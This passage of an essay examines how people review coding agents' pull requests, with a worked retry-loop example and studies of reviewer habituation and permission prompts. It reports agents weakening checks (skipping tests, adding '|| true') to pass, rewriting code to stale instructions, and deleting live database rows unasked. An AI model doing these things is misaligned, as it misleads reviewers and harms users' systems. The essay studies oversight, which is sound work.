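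Both studies also judged the agents' work by tests, which would not have caught the mistake with the zero invoices. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, a language model rewrote each task as a detailed specification, and the researchers wanted tests that would accept any solution to the task as described. This makes the benchmark fair, but it removes much of the vagueness that project knowledge normally resolves. A file could make a change more acceptable to the maintainers without making it pass more tests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for conventions that an agent wouldn't expect.

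Zigler goes further and proposes writing down as much expert knowledge as possible before any agent starts. At a five-hour hackathon, he spent about two hours on preparation, including ten planning documents and a long dictation about how students learn. The agents then built an educational website whose structure needed no rework. But this was one project by one person, with no comparison group, and Zigler works for a company that sells tools to software teams.

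Written rules also go out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 repositories, 23.0% of which had outdated references to code in their instruction files. A person who reads an old instruction may notice that it no longer matches the code, but agents tend to follow the file. In experiments reported in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex rewrote existing modules to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

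Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation largely solved the problem. The agents then followed the code in nine out of ten choices and no longer rewrote existing modules. This priority makes sense only if the code is right. A team that has just adopted a new convention may want documentation to take priority, because most of its existing code still follows the old convention.

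### What remains with the reviewer

A recorded rule is less useful without its reason. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a finding that 74% of the directives in agents' instruction sets give no reason. Suppose the billing team's file says "keep cancelled invoices in the export", and someone opens an issue to remove them. The agent can't tell which instruction to follow. If the file also says that the customer's accounting software needs those invoices, the agent can point out the conflict, and the team will know that it can drop the rule when the customer changes software.

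Practice on existing code wouldn't help here either. An agent that rewrote the export function under PRAXIS might learn that the file includes invoices with a total of zero. But the issue is a request to change that behavior, and nothing in the code shows that the request is a mistake.

For a rule like this one, a test that every invoice number appears in the file would be safer than a written instruction, because it fails whenever someone breaks the rule, even if they haven't read it. A comment beside the test can give the reason. Giving the agent better access to issues, chats and meeting notes would also help with anything people have discussed in writing. Some of the remaining knowledge, such as who is working on what this week, changes too quickly to keep up to date in a file, and some is confidential.

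The hardest part to record is the kind of judgement Polanyi described. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that the best senior developers stand out for their taste in where and how to change a program, and asked how anyone could define or measure that taste. Naur similarly claimed that nobody can write down a program's theory completely.

Reviewers don't automatically have this knowledge. Someone who joined the billing team last month has never heard of the phone call, and may know less about the code than an agent that has just searched all of it. Requiring human approval protects the customer's import only if the approver knows about it or thinks to ask who uses the file.

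## What skills does judging an agent's diff take?

Knowing to ask who uses the export file is a skill, and people can learn which questions to ask faster than they can learn years of project history.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* and a tutorial from Real Python, a site that teaches Python, are guides to reviewing an agent's code for working programmers. Both recommend letting automatic tools handle routine mistakes and spending most of the reading time on the riskiest code. The guides are based on their authors' experience rather than on experiments, and GitHub sells both a coding agent and an automatic reviewer. Researchers have studied some of the steps but have done very little work on others.

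### A change that looks fine

Suppose a few charges fail in the billing program's nightly run because the payment service takes too long to answer. A colleague in finance opens an issue: "Some charges time out every night and we have to sort them out by hand. Can the program retry them?" An agent proposes this change (import lines omitted):

```
  # billing/charge.py
+ MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3
+
  def charge_invoice(invoice, client):
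-     payment = client.charge(invoice.customer_id, invoice.total_cents)
+     """Charge the customer, retrying if the payment service times out."""
+     for attempt in range(1, MAX_ATTEMPTS + 1):
+         try:
+             payment = client.charge(invoice.customer_id, invoice.total_cents)
+             break
+         except PaymentTimeout:
+             if attempt == MAX_ATTEMPTS:
+                 raise
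+             time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
      invoice.mark_paid(payment.id)

  # tests/test_charge.py
+ def test_retries_after_timeout(invoice, monkeypatch):
+     monkeypatch.setattr("time.sleep", lambda seconds: None)
+     client = Mock()
+     client.charge.side_effect = [PaymentTimeout(), Payment(id="p1")]
+     charge_invoice(invoice, client)
+     assert client.charge.call_count == 2
+     assert invoice.payment_id == "p1"
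```

The new code calls the payment service up to three times instead of once. It waits two seconds after the first timeout and four after the second, and stops with an error if the third attempt also times out. The test replaces the payment service with a mock, a stand-in whose responses are set in advance. This mock times out on the first call and returns a payment on the second.

The change has a defect that could cost customers money, but someone skimming the diff would find little to object to. The function is short and clearly described. It limits the number of attempts, waits longer after each failure and doesn't hide the final error. The test has a sensible name, and all the automated checks pass.

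### Before reading the code

A careful reviewer starts with the issue and writes down what a correct change would do. Here the reviewer might write, "If the payment service times out, the program tries again, and the customer pays exactly once." The colleague in finance didn't mention the single payment because it seemed obvious. Writing this down takes a minute and gives the reviewer a standard for judging the diff that doesn't come from the agent.

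This step catches misread requests. Real Python describes a common failure in which the agent misunderstands the prompt but flawlessly implements its misreading. A reviewer who opens the diff first may check only whether the code does something in a sensible way, rather than whether it does what was requested. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who finds AI-generated code harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent".

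The best evidence for the step is indirect, because it comes from AI reviewers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), language models reviewed five short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Without a specification of the correct behavior, the share of reviews that caught the bug ranged from 0% to 100% across functions, depending on how hard it was to infer that behavior from the code. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. In all five of its reviews, one model missed this, flagged a sorting assumption instead, and declared the function correct. People may behave differently, and five functions are a very small sample, but a human reviewer who doesn't know which method the business uses would have the same problem.

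Next, the reviewer checks whether the change does only what the request needs, and whether the project needs the change. This catches unrequested edits and solutions to the wrong problem. If the reviewer can't describe a pull request's purpose in one sentence, or if it touches more than five unrelated files, GitHub suggests asking for a smaller one.

The retry change is small enough, with one function and one test. Asking about the need for it reveals more. If the reviewer asks what "sort them out by hand" involves, the colleague in finance explains that they first look up each charge on the payment provider's website, because some charges went through despite the timeout. The agent's loop leaves out that check. The agent had no way to read this tacit knowledge, but a reviewer who doesn't think to ask can still find the problem in the code.

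### Reading the tests and checking the checks

It helps to read the tests before the function and ask what incorrect code would still pass them. An agent that writes the code and the tests may build the same mistaken assumption into both. Real Python warns that agents often test against mocks, so the tests can pass even when the code would fail in real use.

In the retry test, the mock either times out or returns a payment. A real payment service can also charge the customer and then respond after the timeout, which the mock never simulates. The test counts the program's two payment requests but not how many times the customer is charged.

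GitHub recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. This rule excludes tests that would have passed anyway and so provide no evidence that the fix works. The retry test satisfies the rule because the old function stops at the first timeout. A test that follows the rule shows that the new code does something the old code didn't, but it can still miss a serious side effect.

The reviewer then looks for weakened checks. An agent can get a passing result by deleting or skipping a failing test, lowering the share of code that the tests must cover, or adding `|| true` to a command, which makes it report success even when it fails. GitHub advises reading changes to tests and check settings before any application code, and accepting no weakening without an explicit justification. Its guide gives no figure for how often agents weaken checks, but a brief check is still worthwhile because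 a reviewer who relies on the passing result has no other reason to look.

One line in the retry diff might look suspicious because it replaces `sleep` during the test, but it is harmless and only saves the test from waiting two seconds. The diff changes no settings.

### Searching for code that already exists

Agents sometimes write code that the project already has, perhaps under another name. Reviewers can catch this by doing a quick search for an existing version of every new helper function. The retry diff adds no helper function, but its loop serves the same purpose as one, so the reviewer searches the repository for `PaymentTimeout`.

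The search leads to the code for refunds, which uses an existing helper named `send_once`. The helper also makes up to three attempts, but it sends the same idempotency key, the refund's number, with each one. The payment service stores the key and doesn't carry out the same request twice. The agent has therefore duplicated the helper but left out its most important feature, the key.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure how often agents repeat existing code. They took 617 pull requests from crewAI, the Python project with the most pull requests in AIDev. A model turned each function into a list of numbers *v*, so that functions with similar purposes should get similar numbers even if their wording differs. The score of a pull request is the closest match between any new function *f* and any existing function *g*:

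```
score = max over all f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))
```

A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153, a statistically significant difference.

The score measures resemblance, so the result doesn't mean that agents produced nearly twice as many duplicates. Two functions can resemble each other for good reasons. Because the score takes the closest match, a pull request with many new functions will tend to score higher than one with few, even if each function is equally original. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that someone had just moved or renamed, but checked only ten results by hand. They also warn that one project may not represent others.

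The same paper has a finding about reviewers' feelings that has been repeated more widely than it should be. Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on people's review comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' changes scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness than comments on people's changes, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They conclude that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant, so that redundancy builds up unnoticed.

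The data don't show this, though it may be true. A reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed, and the study didn't measure whether reviewers noticed the redundancy. The classifier was trained on general English and may misclassify technical discussion. GitHub stretches the result further by claiming that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code. The study measured the tone of comments, which is weak evidence of how reviewers felt when approving.

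People do catch some of this duplication. Watanabe and colleagues found that 58 of the 214 agent-assisted pull requests that developers revised during review needed restructuring, in some cases to remove duplicated code.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to compare the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the contents of each repository. Of these comments, 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references. In one comment that it caught, the reviewer of a documentation change pointed out that another function was more commonly used to evaluate data in batches.

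The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher in a repository with ten times as many code files. Farrag found a similar pattern in people's pull requests in the same repositories, and no robust difference between the two groups. Pointing to existing code therefore seems to be an ordinary part of reviewing rather than something agents have made necessary. But the comments concern conventions and locations as well as duplicates, so they can't show whether agents duplicate code more than people do.

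### Following one invoice, then running the code

The reviewer picks the most important path through the change and follows the data from input to output, including what happens when something fails. GitHub's ten-minute review plan gives this step three minutes, more than any other step. Real Python recommends starting with the parts where a mistake would do the most damage, such as access control and code that handles outside input, instead of reading the diff from top to bottom.

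Boundaries between programs deserve particular attention, because every line of code can be correct while the code as a whole relies on a wrong assumption about what the other program does. Code at these boundaries can also hide errors. One of Real Python's examples tries to load a settings file, catches any error, and continues with no settings, so nobody learns that the file is damaged.

The reviewer traces the retry change by following a single invoice. The program sends the customer's number and the amount to the payment service. The service charges the customer, but its response arrives too late, so the program times out and sends the request again. Nothing in the new request marks it as a repeat, so the service charges the customer a second time. The program then stores the ID of the second payment, and its records show only one payment for the invoice.

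The defect is that the retry loop treats a timeout as a failed charge, even though the charge may have gone through. In the worst case, all three attempts take the money and then time out, so the customer pays three times and the program still lists the invoice as unpaid.

The next step is running the change, which can expose calls to functions that don't exist, missing settings and wrong results that look plausible on the page. Real Python gives the example of a function that should average each pair of neighboring numbers in a list. Given four numbers, it returns two averages without raising an error. A reviewer who worked out beforehand that there should be three will see the mistake at once.

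A routine run would not reveal the retry defect, because a provider's test system normally answers in time. The reviewer has to write a stand-in for the payment service that records a charge on each call, waits past the time limit on the first, and answers normally on the second. After one run, the stand-in has recorded two charges for one invoice. The reviewer used the trace to decide what to run, and the result is evidence of the defect that the agent's user can't easily dismiss.

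The repair replaces the loop with the existing helper and uses the invoice number as the key:

```
payment = send_once(client.charge, invoice.customer_id,
                    invoice.total_cents, key=invoice.number)
```

The new stand-in can replace the mock in the test, which should then require exactly one recorded charge.

### Deciding what evidence is still missing

Before approving, the reviewer lists what they still don't know. For the repaired change, they don't know whether the payment service honors keys for charges as it does for refunds, or how long it stores them, which matters because the next night's run may try the same invoice again. The provider's documentation may answer both questions. If it doesn't, somebody has to try it in the test system. Making the list catches claims that sound settled but that nobody has checked, such as the agent's claim in its description that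 the retry is safe. GitHub's documentation suggests asking the agent which assumptions it made about business logic, which at least gives the reviewer a list to check.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what evidence they want before approving a pull request. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI.

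| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are what most often suffices for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through all critical cases is what most often suffices | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the difficult logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
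| Approve and document the doubt if one part remains uncertain | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval if one part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Rahman and colleagues compared each person's two answers and found that 64.9% trusted the AI-written code less at first, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written code more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written code.

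Respondents used tests more often on AI-written code, yet fewer considered them enough for approval. The retry change shows why these answers can both make sense. Its test was worth reading because of what it left out, and that omission also made the test a poor basis for approval.

Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they spend on them. For AI-written changes, running the code rose from seventh place to fifth on average, and understanding the intent from the pull request's description fell from first to fourth. That drop doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice to start from the intended behavior, because an agent may have written the description, in which case the original issue is a better source. Design and maintainability also fell, which is more worrying given Naur's argument.

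*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports what respondents had started or stopped doing since AI-written pull requests became common. Of the 200 people who gave substantive free-text answers, 125 (62.5%) described deeper validation, such as running changes locally or checking edge cases, and 119 (59.5%) described asking for the intent, an owner, or provenance (which parts an AI generated and which a person edited). Each group was about half of everyone surveyed. One respondent now asks "who will own the change after merge".

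The companion paper also shows that the evidence people want depends on the type of change. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept a human-written change and 73.6% an AI-written one. For a restructuring that supposedly leaves behavior unchanged, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. Passing tests are weak evidence that behavior is unchanged, as the change to the zero invoices showed. For security-sensitive code, few were likely to accept either (8.4% and 5.4%).

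The AI version of this question always came second and asked about additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Both papers also rely on self-reports. The researchers recruited by email and on LinkedIn, which may have attracted people with strong views, and most reviewers prefer to describe themselves as careful. The survey is good evidence of the standards reviewers think they should apply, but much weaker evidence of what they do when they are busy.

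### Which of these skills has anyone measured?

Most available research concerns faults in agents' code, or what reviewers say and write. It rarely measures how well a reviewer carries out a particular step. No experiment seems to have compared the defects found by a group of reviewers given a procedure like this one with those found by a group working as usual.

Review comments offer a partial record of what people pay attention to. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 comments on specific lines in 3,177 agent pull requests from AIDev. A language model sorted 19,007 of them into twelve themes:

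| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Correct behavior, logic and new features | 38.5% |
| Restructuring, simplification and redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing or restoring something | 10% |
| Tests | just over 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Four smaller themes together | about 5% |

The 10% for undoing and restoring fits the advice to check scope, because many of these comments ask the agent to revert a change. The small share for tests could mean reviewers seldom question them, or that the tests were mostly fine. Comments also show only what reviewers decided to write down. A reviewer who traces a payment through three files and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment.

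Haider and Zimmermann found that security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones, while documentation was the main theme in 6.4% of rejected ones and 12.5% of accepted ones. They suggest that reviewers ask for better documentation once they are satisfied with the logic, whereas security problems are more likely to get a change rejected. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

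The theme counts are also approximate. The model's label matched a human's for 79% of the 571 comments in a test sample, and the paper doesn't describe any step for filtering out automatic reviewers' comments. It also doesn't include a comparison with human-written changes. Because the largest theme includes requests for new features, the figures don't show how many comments were about bugs.

Experiments can show more directly whether reviewers accept wrong code. Rahman and colleagues summarize one in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Whether they were told that a person or an AI had written it made no detectable difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller laboratory study with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written the code did more of some kinds of checking and performed better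 in some respects. However, the students were repairing the code, not deciding whether to merge it.

The larger experiment gives some support to asking for a simpler change before trying to judge a complicated one. Support for looking for weakened checks, tracing data across boundaries and running the change still comes mainly from practitioners' advice. The retry example may make these steps look more effective than they are, because its defect was invented and whoever invented it already knew where to find it.

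## Do reviewers look less closely as they approve more?

A reviewer might carefully trace payments through an agent's first few pull requests, find nothing wrong, and stop bothering by the fiftieth. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to something repeated without consequence. To demonstrate it in code review, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers over time, measure how closely they examine each change, and know which changes were wrong. Nobody seems to have done all three. The longest studies lack information on whether the code was correct, and the experiments with known faults last about an hour.

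### 400 reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the human reviews in AIDev, the public dataset of agents' pull requests. Of the 2,494 people who had reviewed agents' pull requests, it covers the 400 who had reviewed at least ten. They submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. The median reviewer submitted 17, and 52 people submitted at least 50 each.

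A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes, or only comment. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and compared the two parts. The approval rate, the share of reviews that approve, rose from 30.1% in the earlier part to 36.8% in the later one. They also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with agents' pull requests at the time. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two percentages.

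| Reviewer's experience | Approved | Requested changes | Only commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first reviews) | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 11.3% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 8.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 7.9% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 57.4% |
| 7 | 32.6% | 7.3% | 60.1% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| 10 (latest reviews) | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

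Even in the last group, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals. Of the 400 reviewers, 52 never approved anything and only five approved every time. Habituation is usually a worry when people see almost nothing but acceptable work, and most of these reviewers were not in that position, or at least did not act as if they were.

But a low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most changes. Someone who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has submitted three reviews, only one of them an approval. The rate would therefore also rise if agents needed fewer rounds of correction before approval.

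The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. If every reviewer counts equally, the rate rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Much of that variation must be noise, because one extra approval changes the rate by 12.5 points for someone with eight reviews on each side of the midpoint. Even so, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an average rise this large (p < 0.000001).

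The 14.5-point rise between the first and last groups is less reliable than the 6.1 figure. Yu and colleagues say the ten groups cover all 400 reviewers. In their September follow-up paper, they report almost the same ten approval rates but attribute them to the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews each. If the follow-up is right, the larger figure describes only these more active reviewers. Either way, the busiest reviewers count for more in it.

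### Fewer comments and longer waits

Reviewers also wrote less. Yu and colleagues found that comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first group to 0.79 in the last, and that the number of words in these comments fell from 18.6 per review to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review in the later period, while those whose rate had barely changed wrote about as many as before.

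By contrast, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Reviewers learned from experience that agents' code was usually good, and reasonably came to trust it more.
- Reviewers had a growing backlog, so they took longer to get to each pull request and eventually tended to approve it.
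- Reviewers became habituated and inspected the code less after many good experiences.

They favor habituation over trust as the explanation, mainly because of the comments. They think reviewers who had merely gained trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

I doubt the comments can settle this. Reviewers mostly comment on a line because they want something changed, so one who finds nothing to fix will write little, however carefully they have read. If agents' code improved between January and July 2025, approvals would rise and comments would fall, especially for the reviewers who saw the greatest improvement. Yu and colleagues analyzed four agents individually, and all four received updates during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents did improve.

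The researchers compared the sizes of the pull requests to check whether they had become easier, and the median number of changed lines stayed flat. This rules out smaller pull requests as an explanation, but they could still have become easier, because two 40-line changes can differ a great deal in how much is wrong with them.

Reading less closely may also be sensible. A reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent with documentation can spend less time on its documentation changes and more on its payment code. Reading less closely becomes a problem when the reviewer misses defects they would have caught before, but the data contain no count of missed defects.

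The waiting times don't measure how long anyone spent reading, because they also include time when the pull request sat in a queue overnight. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew, that reviewers put off routine agent pull requests, or that agents submitted them at different times of day. They infer from the comments that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code. The backlog explanation also has little direct support, since reviews that took longer were only slightly more likely to end in approval, and that difference could be due to chance.

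### Did the reviewers change, or did the code?

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. If approval rose only because agents improved, it should depend on the date and not on the reviewer's experience. For each of the 343 reviewers whose data allowed it, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the date and the number of agent reviews the person had already done. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of reviewers, and a later date was associated with more approval for 46%. They conclude that experience drives the rise in approval.

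This is useful evidence, but experience and date rise together for any one person, and 17 reviews are probably too few for a model to separate their effects. The average coefficients also seem to be in different units, 0.11 per review for experience and −0.007 per day for date. An effect of −0.007 per day adds up over several months, so the date effect isn't necessarily the smaller one.

A link between experience and approvals also wouldn't prove that reviewers had become lenient. After three months with an agent, a team may have written better instructions for it and learned which tasks it handles well, so the agent's later pull requests would deserve more approvals. This is especially likely when the reviewer gave the agent the task, which Agarwal and colleagues found to be common.

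The results for individual agents don't settle the question. Approval rose by 9.1 points among people who reviewed Copilot's changes (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3). It rose by 3.8 points for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor, but each of these three changes could be due to chance. Copilot may have improved more than the others, or its result may stand out only because it had by far the most reviewers.

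Yu and colleagues then looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Among them, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. They interpret this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one particular agent. They add that almost none of these people had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison. All of the agents might also have improved at once.

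The approval rate for human-written pull requests fell over the same period, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, people approved in 30.7% of their reviews of agents' changes and 37.8% of their reviews of human changes. By June, the rate for human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes, which reached 41.7% in July. The July rate for human changes was lower still, at 22.2%, but it is based on only 207 reviews.

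This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general. It doesn't show that they came to trust agents too much, because better agents would produce the same pattern. Human-written changes may also have become harder to approve, if developers began giving the easy tasks to agents.

The comparison also mixes different people. Although 728 reviewers appear in both sets, only 26 reviewed enough of agents' changes in both the earlier and later months for Yu and colleagues to follow them individually. The June paper reports a fall in the approval of human-written changes, but the September follow-up, which uses overlapping months from the same repositories, reports no directional change.

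Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people went through more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, so more approval doesn't necessarily mean that agents' changes get through review more easily.

### The wording of review comments

Reviewers who were losing interest might write vaguer or more repetitive comments, as well as fewer of them. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* on 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. They expected the wording to deteriorate before approvals rose, which would let a program use the wording as an early warning.

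They chose four simple measures of how much a comment conveys. One of them, entropy, measures how varied the words in a comment are:

```
H = −Σ p(w) · log2 p(w)
```

Here *p(w)* is the share of the comment's words that are *w*. An eight-word comment has an entropy of 3 bits if all its words are different, and less if any repeat. The table gives all four measures and the average comment length.

| Measure | What it captures | First reviews | Latest reviews |
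|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | How far the text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Entropy | Variety of words within a comment, in bits | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Names from the code, file paths and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructiveness | Share of comments with a question, a code block or a verb such as "rename" | 73.3% | 70.7% |
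| Length | Average number of words | 17.6 | 17.5 |

None of the four measures declined significantly. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, and short texts can hide differences in vocabulary, so the researchers repeated the analysis on comments of at least 15 words. They found no significant decline there either.

Taken with the June results, this means that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments stayed about as long and as specific. That is evidence against the idea that reviewers were leaving an empty remark on every change. It is much weaker evidence about whether reviewers stopped reading, because those who did would approve changes without commenting, and an analysis of comments can't include those approvals.

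The measures are also crude. Eight different words score 3 bits whether they are small talk or a warning that a customer will pay twice. A question mark counts as constructive whatever the question is.

Yu and colleagues did find a change with a more complicated method. They had a model turn each comment into a list of numbers, as Huang and colleagues did with functions. For each reviewer, they averaged the lists from the earlier half of the comments, did the same for the later half, and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance averaged 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each reviewer's comments into a random order.

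They overstate the case when they call this evidence of habituation that simple measures miss. Each reviewer's comments changed in a different direction, with no common trend toward apparent carelessness. An attentive reviewer's comments would probably change somewhat too, because comments written in the same week often concern the same pull request or feature, and by summer the project has moved on to something else. Shuffling the comments removes this grouping, which makes the two halves more alike.

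The method would not work well as an alarm either. The researchers trained a program to classify five consecutive comments as coming from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's history. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing "later" would have been right 55% of the time. Contrary to what the researchers expected, changes in approval helped predict later changes in how technical the comments were, with only weak signs of the reverse.

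### Dangerous commands among the permission prompts

Reviewers in AIDev often withheld approval. Claude Code users, by contrast, approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of plans. Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users approve prompts reflexively, but attentive users would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless.

Anthropic's earlier post on the same feature, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither post describes its sample well enough to show whether the difference reflects a rise over time.

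According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the remaining prompts. If users had silenced mostly routine commands, those prompts should be riskier than average, which makes the high rate harder to defend. But many harmless commands still produce a prompt, and Anthropic does not say what share of approvals were mistakes.

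To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check that now replaces most prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused six that the check allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

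The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct sign in these studies that people miss more as they approve more, because the commands were known to be dangerous, so safer commands can't explain the drop in refusals.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less impressive than it looks, partly because the two figures come from different people, as each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see it. Even if it did, people who click through prompts without reading will reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read each one, so the late group may already contain more careless people. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of either group.

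Even at the start, most testers missed the command. If the early refusal rate of 17% had held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused it instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it. Fatigue that built up during the session explains little of why people approved a dangerous command. Some testers may already have had the habit from years of clicking through similar dialogs, but the experiment can't show that.

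Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and no outsider has published a replication of the experiment. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a paid test could do real damage. Developers who could damage their own databases have more reason to read the commands, so the setup may exaggerate how often people miss dangerous ones in real work.

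The comparison with the check also lacks a figure for false alarms, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. The earlier post gives one for an older version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. That version also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully examine every action. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

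Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model judged how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

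None of this measures code review. A permission prompt interrupts other work and takes a few seconds to answer, whereas reviewers usually set aside time to read a diff, which may take half an hour. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users can be critical when they have something substantial to judge.

### Do people read differently when they know an AI wrote the code?

If developers have learned to approve AI-written code with little checking, they might read code less closely when it is labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a label with an eye tracker, which records where on the screen a person is looking.

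The researchers recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organizations in Europe, with seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, and had up to ten minutes for each file. In two of the files, a comment marked some passages as the output of CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all of the code. It came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, when AI code generators were not yet in common use. The researchers had shortened it and planted some faults.

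The assignment rotated, so some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it. Any difference in how they read it must therefore come from the label, not the code. The repository data can't isolate this effect, because agents' pull requests on GitHub differ from human ones in many ways besides their author.

Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short or simple passages.

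The other measure was the length of the eye's jumps between resting points. Short jumps usually mean detailed reading and long ones mean scanning. Jump length did not change with the label, and averaged 85 to 110 pixels on most passages in both versions. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the code they believed to be AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly.

That depends on using the length of the jumps to measure thoroughness. An earlier study that Khojah and colleagues cite found a correlation between the time people spend looking at faulty code and the number of bugs they find, so the extra seconds may have helped. But only the labeled version came with a prompt, and 14 participants reported using it in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time whether or not they distrust the author. Khojah and colleagues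 didn't measure how many of the planted faults people found, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time helped.

Participants' accounts of how they read did not always match the recordings of their eye movements. Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed their approach, one of them explaining that "it's all code", yet many of them gave the labeled passages some extra attention. One test manager trusted AI-written code more than human code and said he paid little attention to it unless he had time to spare, but he spent longer on the labeled passages. This mismatch is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one by Rahman and colleagues, in which most respondents said they require more evidence for AI-written changes.

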